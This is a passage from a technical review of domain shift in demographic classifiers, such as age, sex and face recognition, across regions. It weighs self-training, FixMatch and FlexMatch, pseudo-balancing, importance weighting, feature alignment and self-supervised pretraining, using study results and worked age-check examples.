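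The reason may be the quality of the Asian and Indian training pictures, in which faces filled more of the frame than in the test photographs. A recogniser trained on them was therefore tested on an unfamiliar kind of image, even when the people came from the same group. Data from the target region can be worse than data from elsewhere if the pictures are unlike those the classifier will be used on.

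Next, Gwilliam and colleagues tried 89 ways of dividing the people in a training set among the four groups. Each set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each. They measured bias by the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero if all the accuracies are equal.

| Share of people in training | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
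| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| All African | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

A training set with equal shares of each group left an accuracy gap of nine percentage points between Caucasian faces and the two lowest groups. Raising the African share to 30% reduced the variance without lowering the average accuracy. The exact figure of 30% is uncertain, because moving 83 people from one group to another sometimes changed the variance by nearly four points. The more reliable result is that sets with 40%, 60% and 100% African faces also had lower variance than the balanced set.

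Training on 25% African and 75% Asian faces gave the lowest variance, with nearly equal accuracy for the four groups, but accuracy was lower for every group than with the balanced set. Training on half African and half Caucasian faces gave higher accuracy on Asian and Indian faces than the balanced set did, even though the mix contained no Asian or Indian people and the balanced set had 1,250 of each. Someone who judged by variance alone would choose the African and Asian mix over the African and Caucasian one, although it gave lower accuracy for all four groups.

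Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of adding the same number of pictures to a balanced set. Adding five pictures of each person already in a group almost always helped more than adding new people with ten pictures each. This is probably specific to recognition, where the model has to learn how much one person's face can vary. An age estimator has to learn how people of the same age differ, so new people should help it more.

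### How large the shift is

The table compares the experiments. "Error at home" is the error on data from the source region, and percentages are the share of answers that are wrong.

| Study | Source region | Target region | Attribute | Error at home | Error abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachina and colleagues | United States | Six other countries | Sex, from X-rays | AUROC above 0.98 | AUROC above 0.90 in most sets |
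| Bachina and colleagues | United States | Six other countries | Age band, from X-rays | AUROC above 0.80 | AUROC above 0.80 in most sets |
| Bachina and colleagues | United States | Six other countries | Race, from X-rays | AUROC above 0.82 | Predictions far from census figures |
| Go and colleagues | Mostly White faces | Philippines | Age, from faces | 3.6 years (guessed age), 5.7 (true age) | 7.1 years |
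| Helleringer and colleagues | Mostly European and East Asian faces | Senegal | Age, from faces | 4 to 5 years with small sets | 4.6 years with local labels |
| Jahani and colleagues | A European country | A South Asian country | Sex, from phone records | 25.7% | 25.5% after local retraining |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | Caucasian faces | African faces | Identity | 10.9% | 28.5% |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | African faces | Caucasian faces | Identity | 14.5% | 17.6% |

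When a classifier moved without local labels, its error abroad was typically 1.1 to 2.6 times its error at home. This range covers the Filipino test, all twelve moves between groups in Gwilliam and colleagues' first experiment, and the X-ray AUROCs, roughly converted into error rates. It excludes race, which the American classifiers mostly failed to predict. It is a rough guide for age checks, because only the Filipino test estimated age from faces, and it used 40 photographs.

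False positive rates at a fixed threshold can differ far more, by a factor of 100 in NIST's study. Grother and colleagues criticise academic papers for reporting false negatives at a fixed false positive rate. This amounts to giving each group its own threshold, but most real systems use one threshold for everybody. AUROC also doesn't capture how error rates differ at a shared threshold, so the X-ray figures probably understate the differences a hospital would see if it used the software unchanged.

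How much accuracy a classifier loses in a new region depends first on whether the attribute affects the data in the same way there. Sex affects chest X-rays in much the same way in Boston and Hanoi, but it affects phone habits differently in Europe and South Asia. The variety and quality of the training images also matter, sometimes more than whether the people in them resemble the people being classified.

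A modest number of local labels can remove much of the loss. Jahani and colleagues needed 5,000 to 10,000 people per country, and Helleringer and colleagues needed a few hundred. Collecting even a few hundred reliable ages is hard in places that don't register births. It was possible in Niakhar only because fieldworkers had been visiting the same households for 50 years.

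## Self-training on unlabelled faces from other regions

The simplest way to learn from unlabelled faces is self-training, which has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Run it on unlabelled pictures from the target region. Each prediction comes with a confidence, such as 97% "female".
3. Keep only the predictions above a confidence threshold and treat them as true labels. These are the pseudo-labels.
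4. Retrain the classifier on the pseudo-labelled pictures, usually together with the labelled ones.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new classifier and repeat.

Self-training can correct an offset between regions without labels from the target region. In the two-region example, where B needs a cut-off of 1.5, suppose the developer pseudo-labels everyone in B with A's cut-off of 1.0, keeps all the predictions, moves the cut-off halfway between the average scores of the pseudo-minors and the pseudo-adults, and repeats the process with the new cut-off. The cut-off rises to 1.22 after one round, 1.34 after two and 1.47 after five. Over those five rounds, the share of B's minors who pass falls from 30.9% to about 17%.

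This works because B has as many minors as adults and their scores form two similar clusters. If B had three minors for every adult, the cut-off would settle near 1.2, and about 24% of minors would still pass.

The shift between regions also has to be small enough for most of the first pseudo-labels to be right. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this on photographs of high-school seniors labelled by gender. A classifier trained on portraits from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them only to 77%. Self-training in chronological stages on 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between raised it to 84%.

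Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which a classifier is perfect on the source, wrong on every target example, and still wrong on all of them after self-training on the target. Their bound on the error at least doubles with each intermediate stage, so extra stages also weaken the guarantee. Photographs from different years form a natural sequence, but it is less clear what would lie between British and Indonesian faces. Mixing in more and more target pictures does not count as a gradual shift, and it did not help in their experiments.

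A classifier's pseudo-labels are its own predictions, so retraining on them may leave it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues avoided this with regularisation, a penalty that limits how large the model's weights can become. Without it, accuracy on the portraits was 77% instead of 84%, and adding more unlabelled pictures did not close the gap.

### FixMatch and FlexMatch

FixMatch gives the classifier something to learn by distorting the pictures. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, make two versions of each unlabelled picture. The mild version is at most flipped and shifted a little, while the strong version has heavy distortions and a patch blanked out. The network predicts a label from the mild version. If its confidence is at least 95%, it trains to give the same label to the strong version:

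total loss = labelled loss + λ × unlabelled loss

unlabelled loss = average over unlabelled pictures of 1[confidence ≥ τ] × (−ln p)

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the pseudo-label for the strong version, τ is the threshold and λ is a weight. The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a picture whose mild version scores below the threshold adds nothing to the loss. If the network gives "woman" a probability of 97% for the mild version but only 60% for the strong version, the loss for that picture is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

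On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of animals and vehicles, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labelled pictures and 88.61% with 40. The labelled and unlabelled pictures came from the same collection, so these results don't show how well the method works when the region changes.

A fixed threshold favours the categories that the network already finds easy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, therefore lower the threshold for categories with few confident predictions:

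threshold for category c = τ × β / (2 − β)

β is the number of confident predictions for category c divided by the number for the category with the most. Suppose a gender classifier makes 8,000 confident predictions of "male" and 4,000 of "female". For "female", β is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.95 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.32. With only two categories, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so FlexMatch would accept every "female" prediction, however hesitant.

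With 400 labels on CIFAR-100 (100 categories), FlexMatch reduced the error from 46.42% to 39.94%. Its formula assumes that the unlabelled pool has similar numbers in each category. If a pool contains few minors, the classifier will make few confident predictions of "minor", and FlexMatch will lower the threshold as though minors were hard to recognise. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs in which some digits are much more common than others, FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch, with an error of 6.72% against 1.96% when both had 1,000 labels.

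### How errors feed on themselves

A classifier that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them and repeats them in the next round. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). They reduced it by blending pictures and by including a minimum number of truly labelled examples in each training batch.

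The errors can accumulate even with balanced data. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that FixMatch's pseudo-labels were heavily skewed towards some categories, although the labelled and unlabelled sets each had equal numbers of pictures per category. For example, FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, and the network almost never corrected such mistakes on its own.

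### Retraining a gender classifier on FairFace

Dong and colleagues ran the most direct test of self-training on faces from an under-represented region. They started with a freely available network trained on about 47,000 faces from the data-sharing site Kaggle. They tested it on 2,504 pictures, half of men and half of women, from All-Age-Faces, a mainly East Asian collection. The network labelled 97.94% of the men correctly but only 48.61% of the women. A shortage of women in the training data can't explain this gap, because the Kaggle set is almost exactly half female. The researchers describe the network's training as Western-centric.

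The unlabelled pool was 86,744 pictures from FairFace, a racially balanced dataset, with their gender labels hidden. After each round of pseudo-labelling, an added step called pseudo-balancing kept equal numbers of pictures pseudo-labelled as men and as women and dropped the rest.

A rough calculation shows why this could help. Suppose the pool has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the network is as accurate on them as on the test set. It would label about 1,493 people as men, a third of whom are women, and 507 as women, 96% of them correctly. Keeping 507 people from each group discards many of the mislabelled women, which raises the share of women in the training data with the right label from 49% to 74%.

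The table gives the results on All-Age-Faces. The FixMatch rows use a confidence threshold of 0.9.

| Training on FairFace | Men | Women | Overall | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.94% | 48.61% | 73.28% | 49.63% |
| FixMatch | 97.35% | 54.12% | 75.73% | 55.59% |
| FixMatch with balancing | 82.37% | 77.26% | 79.81% | 93.80% |
| FlexMatch | 67.75% | 90.61% | 79.18% | 74.77% |
| FlexMatch with balancing | 89.62% | 77.10% | 83.36% | 86.03% |
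| True gender labels | 95.36% | 79.71% | 87.54% | 83.59% |

With FixMatch and balancing, overall accuracy rose by 6.53 points. Women's accuracy rose by 28.65 points and men's fell by 15.57, which cut the gap between them from 49.33 points to 5.11, or by about 90%. In the test set, the new classifier mislabelled about 359 fewer women and 195 more men. The abstract gives the reduction in the gender gap as 44.17%, but that is the 44.17-point rise in the selection rate, from 49.63% to 93.80%.

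FlexMatch with balancing has a lower selection rate than FixMatch with balancing, but it looks like the better classifier because its accuracy is nearly the same on women and seven points higher on men. FlexMatch without balancing reversed the original bias and mislabelled almost a third of the men, possibly because it accepted every low-confidence "female" prediction, as in the example above.

Pseudo-labels with FixMatch and balancing gave 46% of the improvement in overall accuracy that FairFace's true labels gave, and 92% of the improvement for women. Even with the true labels, the classifier misclassified one in five East Asian women. Labelled pictures from the target dataset helped far more. Training on a labelled mix of All-Age-Faces and Kaggle pictures gave 95.17% accuracy, and training first on labelled FairFace pictures and then on this mix gave 96.22%, with almost equal accuracy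 for men and women. Some of that advantage may come from learning that dataset's lighting and framing, so labelled East Asian faces from another source might help less.

Small differences between these results don't mean much. In an earlier comparison, Dong and colleagues ran one round without balancing at several confidence thresholds. Accuracy was 77.26% overall and 57.13% for women with a threshold of 0.1, and 79.04% overall and 60.46% for women with a threshold of 0.3. If the probabilities for the two genders add up to 1, as they normally do, both thresholds accept every prediction, so the differences would be chance variation between training runs.

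The same comparison is consistent with errors accumulating over repeated rounds. One unbalanced round with a threshold of 0.9 gave 65.37% accuracy on women, while the repeated procedure gave the 54.12% in the table.

### When balancing makes things worse

Pseudo-balancing assumes that the pool of unlabelled faces contains similar numbers of men and women. The researchers also tried pools that break this assumption or contain faces of only one race. Overall accuracy before retraining was 73.28%.

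| Unlabelled pool | Method | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of FairFace | FixMatch | 75.73% | 79.81% |
| East Asian women only | FixMatch | 81.30% | 71.63% |
| East Asian women only | FlexMatch | 56.04% | 71.87% |
| Black faces only | FixMatch | 71.35% | 74.41% |
| 80% men | FlexMatch | 54.16% | 62.92% |

The pool contained only East Asian women, so every male pseudo-label was wrong. Keeping equal numbers of male and female pseudo-labels therefore made exactly half of them wrong in every round, however much the classifier improved. Accuracy on women in the test set fell to 44.10%, below where it started. Without balancing, the classifier could correctly label more and more of the pool female, and its test accuracy was 74.60% on women and 87.99% on men. Dong and colleagues give a related explanation, that the skew in the pool compounds the starting network's bias.

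Balancing helped FlexMatch on the same pool, but the result was still worse than not retraining. FlexMatch also failed on the pool that was 80% male, labelling only 19.02% of men correctly without balancing. Its rule seems to have treated the shortage of women as a sign that women were hard to recognise.

The content of the pool mattered more than its size. About 12,300 East Asian faces of both sexes, with balancing and a threshold of 0.9, gave 80.59%, as good a result as a pool of all races seven times the size. A pool of Black faces barely improved results on East Asian faces. When the researchers made the FairFace pool exactly half female and also balanced the pseudo-labels, FlexMatch scored only 67.49%, which is hard to explain.

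Developers can also add a fairness penalty to the training objective. *Avoiding Structural Failure Modes in Tabular Fair SSL* (Liang and Li, 2026) studied penalties that push the average predictions for different groups together, using data on income and reoffending. A strong penalty moves predictions towards the middle, so few of them pass the confidence threshold and the unlabelled data stop contributing. For example, if a model gives everyone a 60% probability, the groups have equal averages, but a 95% threshold rejects every pseudo-label. In other cases, the model drifts towards giving everyone the same answer, which removes the gap between groups but makes the model useless.

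### Labels hidden in the unlabelled data

Dong and colleagues hid FairFace's gender labels from the training procedure, but their experiments still depended on human labels of race. FairFace has similar numbers of each race only because crowd workers had judged the race of every face. A company that scraped faces from the web or took them from its own users would get whatever mix those sources contain. The pools of East Asian or Black faces also required race labels.

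The researchers also used labels to decide when to stop training. They stopped training each model when it no longer improved on a labelled set of East Asian faces, 777 men and 773 women. The paper then highlights the settings that scored best on All-Age-Faces. A developer with no labelled faces from the target region could not tell whether to use balancing, which threshold to choose, or whether the retrained classifier was better than the original, and with some of these pools it was worse.

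In *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Ramachandran and Rattani (2024) began with roughly 50 million unlabelled faces and used CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, to find the few that most resembled each FairFace picture. They added these to FairFace, filtered the result for quality, and used CLIP to pseudo-label about 200,000 pictures for 40 traits such as "young". No one labelled the added pictures by hand, but the selection copied the mix of FairFace, which people had annotated. Ramachandran and Rattani also warn that any biases in CLIP may carry over to the new classifier.

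A few hundred labelled local faces would make these methods much more practical, because the developer could check the result. But the developer could also train on those faces, as the Senegalese study did.

### Which groups gain most

Semi-supervised learning is the general name for training on a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one, and self-training is one form of it. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found that it tends to help most where accuracy is already high. They measured this with the benefit ratio:

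benefit ratio = (accuracy with unlabelled data − accuracy with labelled data only) / (accuracy if every example had a true label − accuracy with labelled data only)

If a group's accuracy is 60% with the labelled data alone, 75% after adding unlabelled data and 90% with true labels for all the data, its benefit ratio is 50%. A negative ratio means the unlabelled data lowered the group's accuracy.

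Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on a group's error. One term, which measures the harm from wrong pseudo-labels, is the original classifier's error multiplied by the share of examples that are unlabelled. Another term shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The group gains when the extra examples reduce the bound by more than the wrong labels raise it. With 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples, and a bound that holds with 95% probability, this requires the original classifier's error to be below about 27%.

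This is only a tendency, because the calculation compares two worst cases. In Dong and colleagues' test, accuracy for East Asian women still improved after a single round without balancing, despite a starting error of 51%.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on cars started high and rose steadily, while accuracy on dogs started low and stayed there, or fell if dogs had fewer labelled examples. The same pattern appeared in text classification. One task was to detect toxic online comments, which were grouped by the race they mentioned. With 400 labelled comments sampled at random, the benefit ratios ranged from −13.8% to 29.5%, and three of the eight groups had negative ratios. Balancing the labelled and unlabelled comments left one negative group. With balancing and 800 labelled comments, all eight groups gained, by 3.9% to 25.0%. Many of the ratios are simple fractions such as 1/7 or 1/26,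 which suggests that each was calculated from a small number of comments, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single group's figure.

Later tests partly confirm this. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) reports accuracy for the worst-performing category. On CIFAR-10, the researchers' version of FixMatch raised it from 70.08% to 82.25%, a larger gain than the average across categories. On CIFAR-100, the same method raised average accuracy from 62.62% to 69.28% but lowered the worst category from 28% to 23%. The original FixMatch left that category at 29%, and the researchers ran the CIFAR-100 test only once. On a set of skin images dominated by one diagnosis, plain pseudo-labels reduced the average accuracy across diagnoses from 26.88% to 22.03%, because the common diagnosis received too many of the pseudo-labels.

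Schmutz and colleagues propose a correction. They apply the pseudo-label loss to the labelled examples as well and subtract it:

loss = labelled loss + λ × pseudo-label loss on unlabelled examples − λ × pseudo-label loss on labelled examples

If the labelled examples are a random sample of all the data, the two added terms cancel on average, and the pseudo-labels no longer bias the training. The corrected method raised accuracy to 28.84% on the skin images and to 31% on the worst category of CIFAR-100. But when all the labels come from Britain and the unlabelled faces from Indonesia, the labelled faces are not a random sample of all the faces, so the guarantee does not apply.

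*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) tests a similar correction on age estimation from faces. The network that supplied the pseudo-labels had trained on about 800 people over 30 and between 10 and 800 people under 30. A second network then learned from about 700 labelled faces and 16,500 pseudo-labelled ones. It did worse with ordinary pseudo-labels than a network trained on the labelled faces alone, but better with the correction, even when the first network was fairly weak. Of these experiments, this is the closest to an age check for a poorly represented group, although that group was an age band, not a region.

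### Self-training across regions outside face analysis

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested self-training on real geographic shifts. In one task, models identified land use from satellite pictures taken in later years than the training pictures, and were scored by their accuracy in the region where they did worst.

| Training method | Accuracy in the worst region |
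|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 34.8% |
| FixMatch | 32.1% |
| Noisy Student | 37.8% |
| True labels for the "unlabelled" pictures | 58.7% |

Noisy Student, a form of self-training, finishes training one network before using that network's pseudo-labels to train the next. FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels continuously from the start of training, when many of them are wrong, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this hurt its performance. Even Noisy Student gave only about an eighth of the improvement from true labels.

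Results were worse on a task that required a number instead of a category. The models had to estimate household wealth from satellite pictures of countries that were not in the labelled data. With labelled data alone, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.49 in urban or rural areas, whichever was worse. Noisy Student reduced it to 0.42 and FixMatch to 0.30, although both had unlabelled pictures from the target countries. Pseudo-labelling doesn't transfer easily to such tasks, because a single number has no confidence score to compare with a threshold. An age estimator that outputs only a number of years has the same problem, unless its developer redesigns it to output a probability for each age.

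## Reweighting, aligning and pretraining with unlabelled data

Self-training uses a classifier's predictions as labels, so it fails when too many of them are wrong. Without guessing a label for each picture, developers can also use unlabelled pictures from the target region to decide how much each labelled source picture should count, estimate the target region's mix of ages, make a network represent pictures from both regions similarly, or pretrain the network before it learns from any labels. All of these methods assume that something stays the same between the regions, and unlabelled pictures usually can't confirm that it does.

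### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes the source data resemble the target region by counting some examples more than others. The weight of a picture x is:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Here p_target(x) and p_source(x) are how common pictures like x are in each region. Nobody can write down these probabilities for photographs, so developers estimate their ratio with a second classifier:

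1. Mix the source pictures with an equal number of unlabelled target pictures.
2. Train a classifier to predict which region each picture came from.
3. For each source picture, divide the predicted probability of "target" by that of "source". The result is the picture's weight.
4. Train the age classifier on the labelled source pictures, multiplying each one's loss by its weight.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled source selfies, of which 950 are bright and 50 are dim, and 1,000 unlabelled target selfies, of which 100 are bright and 900 are dim. Each source selfie is weighted by the number of target selfies with the same lighting divided by the number of source selfies with that lighting. A dim source selfie therefore gets a weight of 900/50, or 18, and a bright one gets 100/950, or about 0.105. The 50 dim source selfies then carry 90% of the total weight, which matches the share of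 dim pictures among the target selfies.

The cost is that the result depends heavily on those 50 people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 16,211, or about 62. An average over the 1,000 weighted faces is roughly as uncertain as an average over 62 faces drawn at random from the target region. Developers often cap large weights to reduce this uncertainty. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size rises to 97, but dim pictures carry only 71% of the weight instead of 90%.

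Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, in which a given picture implies the same age in both regions. It also needs overlap between the source and target data. If the source data had no dim selfies, there would be none to give extra weight to. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) illustrates that adaptation is impossible without overlap or some other assumption. With real photographs, a good region classifier can make this problem worse. If it recognises phones or wallpaper common in the target region, it will predict each picture's region with near certainty, and almost every source picture will get a weight close to zero, even though wallpaper has nothing to do with age.

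Reweighting may have no effect under concept shift. In the two-region example, B needs a cut-off of 1.5, but weighting A's faces by how common their scores are in B leaves the cut-off at 1.0, because 1.0 is still the score above which adults outnumber minors among A's faces. After weighting, 30.9% of B's minors still pass, compared with about 17% after self-training.

### Correcting for a different mix of ages

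Label-shift correction needs a trained classifier, its error rates on labelled source data, and its predictions for unlabelled people in the target region. Suppose an age classifier correctly accepts 90% of adults (its TPR) and wrongly accepts 10% of minors (its FPR). In a new region it labels 70% of users as adults. The formula that Jahani and colleagues used for phone records gives the true share of adults:

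(0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 75%

The developer can then adjust each prediction. If adults made up half of the source data and make up 75% of the new region, each person's odds of being an adult triple. Someone with a 40% probability has odds of 0.67 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67%, and the classifier now accepts them.

That adjustment reduces total errors, which may not be what an age check needs. Label shift leaves the FPR unchanged, so a service that chose its cut-off to keep the FPR at 10% has no reason to move it. Lowering the cut-off because most users are adults would let in a larger share of minors. The estimated share is still useful, for example to tell a company roughly how many of its users in a country are under 18.

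The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in the new region, which is true under label shift but usually not otherwise. In the two-region example, half the people in region B are adults, but 62% pass the cut-off of 1.0. With region A's error rates, the formula estimates that 68% are adults. A developer who trusted this estimate would lower the cut-off to 0.63, and the share of B's minors who pass would rise from 31% to 45%. The developer couldn't detect the error from the unlabelled data, because a region with more adults and a region where everyone looks older can produce the same share of "adult" predictions.

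Real regions rarely differ only in their mix of categories. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, collected photographs of scenes and objects from the United States and Asia, with no demographic labels. A network trained on American scenes classified 56.4% of American test pictures correctly and 36.3% of Asian ones. Evening out the categories shrank the drop from 20.1 percentage points to 12.9 for scenes, and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to differences in surroundings and in the objects themselves, such as candles and castles that look different in Asia.

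### Feature alignment

A neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and makes its prediction from them. Feature alignment uses labelled source pictures and unlabelled target pictures to train the network so that the features have the same distribution in both regions. The hope is that a classifier trained on source labels will then work in the target region too. In the two-region example, an ideal alignment would subtract 0.5 from every score in B, so A's cut-off would be right for both regions.

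The best-known version comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). The network has a shared part that computes features and two parts that use them, one to predict the label and one to predict the region. The shared part minimises:

label loss on source pictures − λ × region loss on all pictures

Because of the minus sign, the shared part's training objective improves when the region predictor does worse. In practice, the developer inserts a gradient reversal layer between the two, which passes the features forward unchanged but, in training, multiplies the correction signal coming back from the region predictor by −1. The region predictor keeps learning to tell the regions apart, while the shared part learns to remove the information that distinguishes them. The weight λ controls how strongly the shared part does so.

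The theoretical case for alignment rests on a bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + best joint error

The distance measures how differently the two regions' data are distributed. Two classifiers of the kind in use may disagree at different rates in the two regions, and the distance is twice the largest difference between those rates over all pairs of such classifiers. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that kind could achieve. Alignment reduces the distance, and ordinary training reduces the source error.

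A developer can estimate the first two terms but not the third, the best joint error, because it depends on the target labels. If the third term is large, no single classifier works well in both regions, and low values for the other terms guarantee very little. In the two-region example, the best single cut-off has an error of 16.6% in each region, so the third term is 33%. Adding the 15.9% error in A gives a bound of at least 49%, far above the actual error of 18.8% in B.

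Alignment can also increase the joint error, which can't be measured without labels from the target region. Suppose half of the people in the source region are adults but only a quarter in the target region. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both regions, any classifier that uses them will accept the same share of people as adults in both. A classifier that is perfect in the source region accepts half, so out of 100 people in the target region it wrongly accepts at least 25 of the 75 minors. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind on the joint error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that better alignment means a worse joint error when the mix of labels differs.

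Alignment can select the wrong feature even when both regions have the same mix of ages. Suppose half the people in each region are minors. In the source region, every minor's selfie is bright and every adult's is dim, while in the target region the reverse is true. Brightness is perfectly aligned because its distribution is the same in both regions, but a classifier based on it would get everyone right in the source region and everyone wrong in the target region. This example adapts one in *Support and Invertibility* to faces. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports a related criticism, that a single region predictor aligns the regions only as a whole and ignores the separate clusters within them. This would let one region's minors line up with the other's adults.

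Gokhale, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried alignment on age estimation. They trained on the White faces in UTKFace and adapted to its Black faces without using their age labels. Without adaptation, the MAE was 6.33 years for White faces and 6.99 for Black faces. The best of their 11 adapted models reduced the MAE on Black faces by 0.11 years, to 6.88. The other ten had errors between 7.6 and 8.4 years, worse than with no adaptation. Strong alignment made the network worse at estimating age for both groups, and weak alignment had little effect.

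The researchers also trained a network to estimate the difference in age between two faces, on the theory that a ten-year difference looks about the same everywhere. They then used two labelled faces from the target group to set the scale. The error was 17.9 years, so the idea failed, at least in this form. All of the faces came from one public collection grouped by ethnicity, which makes the shift milder than a real change of country. *Recursively Conditional Gaussian for Ordinal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) tests age estimation across a larger shift, from the research collection MORPH to the celebrity faces in IMDB-WIKI. But this is a change of dataset rather than region, and the experiment sorts ages into ten-year bands, which are too coarse for an age check.

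### Self-supervised pretraining

In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns general features from the unlabelled pictures by solving a task that needs no labels. The developer then uses labelled source pictures to either adjust the whole network or train only a simple layer on top of the fixed features.

In a common version called SwAV, the network sees two distorted versions, s and t, of the same picture. For each it produces an output z, and the procedure assigns each version to a set of clusters, which gives a code q. The training loss is:

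loss = ℓ(z_t, q_s) + ℓ(z_s, q_t), where ℓ(z, q) = −Σ_k q_k × log p_k

Here p_k is the probability of cluster k that the network predicts from z. The loss is low when the network can predict one version's clusters from the other version. To do this, it has to ignore the distortions and represent what is distinctive about the picture.

Pretraining on unlabelled data helps a demographic classifier if the distinctive features it learns include signs of age or sex, and if those features relate to the label in the same way in the source and target regions. Pretraining does not correct a difference in that relationship (concept shift), because the final layer still learns from source labels alone.

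*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest early test. The team at Meta used SwAV to train networks called SEER on a billion random public Instagram pictures, without filtering them or balancing countries. A sample covered 192 countries, although the team excluded pictures from the European Union because of its data protection law.

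The test of the features used frames from videos of people who had given their own age and gender. Each face was paired with the one that had the most similar features among about 24,000 labelled faces. The table gives the share of pairs with the same gender. The first three networks have the same design.

| Pretraining | Darker women | Lighter women | Darker men | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
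| ImageNet, with labels | 58.2% | 75.1% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet, SwAV without labels | 50.3% | 71.6% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Instagram, SwAV without labels | 78.2% | 93.7% | 97.5% | 94.9% |
| Instagram, SwAV, much larger network | 90.3% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% |

Training without labels did not help by itself, since SwAV on ImageNet did worse for women than training with labels. The gain came with the Instagram pictures. Goyal and colleagues credit the diversity of these pictures, but the Instagram set was also hundreds of times larger than ImageNet and contained many more people, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The groups are defined by skin tone and sex, so the result is not direct evidence about regions.

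Ramachandran and Rattani tested pretraining on a small scale, using fewer than 200,000 pictures. They pretrained networks on a curated set of faces, then trained a final layer to classify gender using FairFace's labels.

| Training | Accuracy | Selection rate | Lowest group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard self-supervised method | 86.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| Ramachandran and Rattani's method | 91.1% | 88.5% | 84.2% |
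| FairFace labels only | 90.3% | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet labels, then FairFace labels | 94.2% | 92.3% | 88.7% |

They attribute part of the standard methods' weakness to contrastive training, which teaches a network to push the features of different pictures apart. In a small dataset, many of the pairs it separates show two people of the same gender. Their method uses CLIP's pseudo-labels to avoid separating such pairs. It slightly outperformed training on the FairFace labels alone, but a network pretrained on ImageNet labels did better on every measure. All of these networks used FairFace labels in the final training step and were tested on FairFace pictures, so the results don't show how well they would work in a new region.

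The gains were smaller for a trait closer to age. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the method labelled people as "young" or not with 88.2% accuracy, against 87.2% for the best standard method. The gap in error rates between men and women fell only from 28.8 to 24.9 percentage points.

Results on other kinds of data are also encouraging but depend on how the models are trained after pretraining. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 100 models on health data such as hospital records. In the best cases, models became up to 30% fairer by the paper's measures and lost about 2% in performance. The models did not predict demographic attributes.

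Pretraining for longer can undo the benefit. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) repeatedly tested a network during pretraining on CelebA to see how well its features predicted whether people had called a face attractive. Accuracy rose from 72.0% after 49 passes through the data to 75.8% after 200, but the gap in error rates between men and women grew from 3.2 to 31.7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the later version, and measuring the gap requires faces labelled for both the trait and the group.

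Newer pretrained networks have not removed such gaps either. *FairSplit* (2026) trained an age classifier on the fixed features of DINOv2, a large self-supervised network from Meta. Four measures of the gap between men and women ranged from 7.3 to 35.3 before a correction and from 0.5 to 9.1 after it. However, the correction used sex labels, together with a different trait, to choose which features to keep.

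*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why the choice of pretraining may matter less than developers hope. The researchers built 117 classifiers of findings in chest X-rays on nine public pretrained networks and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUROC, but at the shared threshold 107 had a significant difference in false positive rate in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding.

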